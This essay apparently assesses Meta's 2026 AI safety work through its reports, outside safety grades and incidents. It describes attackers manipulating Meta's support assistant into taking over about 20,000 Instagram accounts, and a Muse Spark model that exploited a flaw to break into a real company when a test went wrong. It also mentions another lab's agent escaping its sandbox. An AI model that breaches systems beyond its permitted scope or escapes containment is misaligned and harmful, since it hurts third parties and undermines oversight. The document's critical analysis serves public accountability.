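Meta tested its new AI model with PropensityBench, a public benchmark developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. The benchmark puts a model under pressure, such as a tight deadline, and records whether it uses a harmful tool when a safe one is available. This matters because a model's ability to do something dangerous doesn't show how likely it is to do it, and a less capable model may be more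 prone to harmful shortcuts. Using a public benchmark also makes it harder for Meta to choose only questions its model handles well. But the test was not fully independent, because Meta ran it and Wang used to run Scale AI.

In June Meta reported on a version of Muse Spark that puts several agents to work on one hard question. The extra reasoning could have made the model more dangerous, but Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that its risk levels were the same as Muse Spark's. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta could not rule out a high risk before safeguards.

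A much longer report, of more than 100 pages, followed in July. It covers Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta rated as high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower with them. The report includes tests of whether the model admits to earlier misbehaviour and whether its actions match its beliefs. Meta also interviewed the model about its training, before release and while it was in use. This is alignment research, and a company interested only in satisfying regulators or reassuring business customers would have little reason to do so much of it. The Virtue AI team probably contributed little to this work, since its members had only just arrived.

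The team was apparently still at Meta on 8 September, when the company published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a detailed account of the Muse agent's safeguards. The post was meant to explain how the agent works so that users could judge how far to trust it. Sheasha is a software engineer and vice president at MSL. The byline includes none of the Virtue AI founders, though they may have contributed a great deal without being named. Still, the post shows that at least one other senior person was responsible enough for agent safety to explain it publicly. This slightly favours the first reading, a working arrangement that failed, because Meta could more easily part with the newcomers if others already knew the system.

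Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October. Developers could use it immediately, and Meta planned to add it to the Muse agent soon afterwards. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the model can remember details from earlier conversations and keep working on a task when it meets obstacles. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also makes good protection more important, because an agent that looks for another route whenever it is blocked may also try to get around security checks.

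The model card, a document that accompanies a release, covered the same three catastrophic risks as before. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated all three risks moderate or lower with them. Meta also trained the model not to share private information without permission. It acknowledged that the model makes mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and recommended that a person confirm any action that can't be undone.

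So Meta was still applying its framework after the Virtue AI staff left, and it was willing to publish an unflattering rating. This is the best direct evidence against a sudden collapse in its safety work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of their departure, because Meta must have done most of the testing for the 12 October launch before the news of 2 October, and the Virtue AI staff may have helped. A model trained and tested entirely after they left would be better evidence.

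Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available soon. Developers therefore had the model before outsiders had all the evidence for that description. Meta's framework requires it to publish its safety report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows some delay. A short delay does little harm if the report changes nothing, but if outside experts find a flaw in the tests, people will already be using the model.

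A more basic weakness of the reports is that Meta wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and graded the results. It consults outside experts where it considers this appropriate. It also understandably withholds the detailed steps of its disaster scenarios because they might help an attacker, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the tests were hard enough.

Meta also released every Muse model described in these reports, so the reports can't show whether Meta would hold a model back because of a bad result. The closest case is the Muse agent, which Zuckerberg said Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security. He didn't say which tests the agent had failed, if any, or what changed during the delay.

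### How outsiders rate Meta

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has graded the leading developers twice in the past year. It collects evidence on each company, partly through a survey, and asks an independent panel of experts to grade six areas from A to F, as American universities do. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Meta a D+, with a score of 1.32. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Z.ai of China ranked just below Meta, with 0.88.

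Meta had scored 1.10 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It was the only one of the eight companies in both editions whose score rose. As Axios noted, it also climbed from sixth place to fourth. However, Meta would have come fourth in July even with its old score, because the scores of the two companies just ahead of it in December had fallen so far.

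The grades for each area are more informative.

| Area | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | B | C |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | B+ | B- |

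Meta improved in the areas where its April publications should have helped, such as safety frameworks and information sharing, but got worse on harms that AI is already causing. The panel used nine indicators for current harms in July and only seven in December, so the lower grade may partly reflect a different test. But of the other seven companies, four improved, two stayed the same and only DeepSeek also fell.

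If the grades are right, Meta got better at describing how it would handle future catastrophes, but its record on everyday harm got worse. Hiring specialists in protecting agents would have been a sensible response, so their early departure is more worrying than Meta's overall score suggests. The institute published the July index about two weeks after news of the hiring, so the grades almost certainly don't reflect the team's work.

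The index measures what a company discloses as well as what it does. A developer with excellent private testing could score badly, and a developer that published a new safety framework would score higher before anyone knew whether it followed it. The institute also has strong views about the risks of advanced AI, which may explain why no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Meta's F in that area is less damning because five other companies also failed. Still, reviewers who held all the companies to the same standard placed Meta well below its main American rivals in almost every area.

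These results are easier to reconcile with a commitment to safety that had long been low and was improving slowly, at least on paper. They don't fit the simplest version of the third reading, in which Meta's commitment was falling steadily before the exit. The next edition will be the first to cover the months since October.

### The Instagram takeovers and the August breach

At the end of May 2026, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. They briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, later put the likely total at 20,225 accounts.

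Stone, the spokesperson who also explained the Virtue AI exit four months later, announced on 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. This was quick if Meta had learned of the flaw only that weekend, but nobody has established when it first knew. People on the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

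Meta blamed a bug, but the failure was similar to the problems Virtue AI's tools were designed to find, because strangers could persuade the assistant to change other people's accounts. A guardrail outside the conversation could have blocked any change until the account's owner confirmed it.

News of the Virtue AI hiring came just over three weeks after the fix. No report has connected the two, and Meta may well have begun talks earlier, since the startup was already a supplier. But the takeovers gave Meta a much more concrete reason to want the team than the troubles at Anthropic that journalists mentioned at the time. They also make it harder to believe that Meta did not need agent security by October, when it was about to offer users an even more capable model.

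In the second incident, Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August. Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an independent firm that tests its models. Irregular had accidentally given the model access to the internet, and the model then exploited a security flaw at a real company.

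OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches in the preceding weeks. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors let Meta's and Anthropic's models reach the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw. Meta's case is therefore less alarming as an escape than OpenAI's, but its model still managed to break into a company that had never agreed to take part in a test.

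Meta said very little about the consequences. It did not name the company that was breached, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an American radio report, described its statement as brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was investigating and would issue a "full retrospective". The framework also commits Meta to updating a model's safety report promptly if a major incident changes its view of the risk. A useful account would have to explain who noticed the breach, how long it lasted, what the model took or damaged, and what Meta now requires of its testers.

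The August breach barely helps to distinguish between the three readings. Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute ranked first for safety, reported that its models had broken into three organisations, so one accident at Meta is weak evidence of unusual carelessness. Irregular's role confirms Zuckerberg's September statement that MSL already used outside evaluators, so they were not simply a replacement for the Virtue AI team.

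The Instagram case is stronger evidence about Meta, because the flaw was in its own assistant and hurt its own users. It fits the decline in Meta's grade for current harms. Meta has published at length about tests it designed, but journalists learned the number of affected accounts from a legal notice it filed with the state of Maine. If this is typical, Meta's voluntary reports probably give too favourable a picture of its safety work.

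Both incidents became public before October, so neither can show that anything got worse after the team left. A count of later incidents wouldn't show that either, because more people are using Meta's agents and the agents can do more. Failures could become more common even if each agent were better protected than before.

### Who leads safety work at MSL now

The framework gives formal responsibility to Wang, as chief AI officer, and to the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom it doesn't name. Wang has to ensure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work on risk, but Meta gives no figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether losing the Virtue AI team left the director short of staff, or whether any of the team had worked for the director. Li, Song and Koyejo had reported to Friedman and Fergus, which suggests that the three were outside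 the director's part of the organisation.

Meta has not announced a successor to the team. Its launch post for Muse Wonder credits "teams across Meta" and doesn't mention a head of safety, but this is normal for a product announcement and doesn't imply that the position is vacant. Sheasha's article is a better clue to who handles agent security, but it dates from September, before the dismissal, and a vice president who explains a product's safeguards may not be in charge of testing them.

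New appointments would be more informative if Meta gave details. If it had quickly hired other specialists in attacking AI agents, that would support the first reading, suggesting that it still wanted the work but had fallen out with these particular people. Hiring product managers for the same positions would point towards the third reading. Job advertisements would be weaker evidence in either case, since companies often fill advertised posts months later or not at all.

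The White House deadline of 31 December for forming an internal safety team is an obvious occasion for Meta to say who leads this work and how many people do it. Outsiders would also need a headcount from before the exit for comparison.
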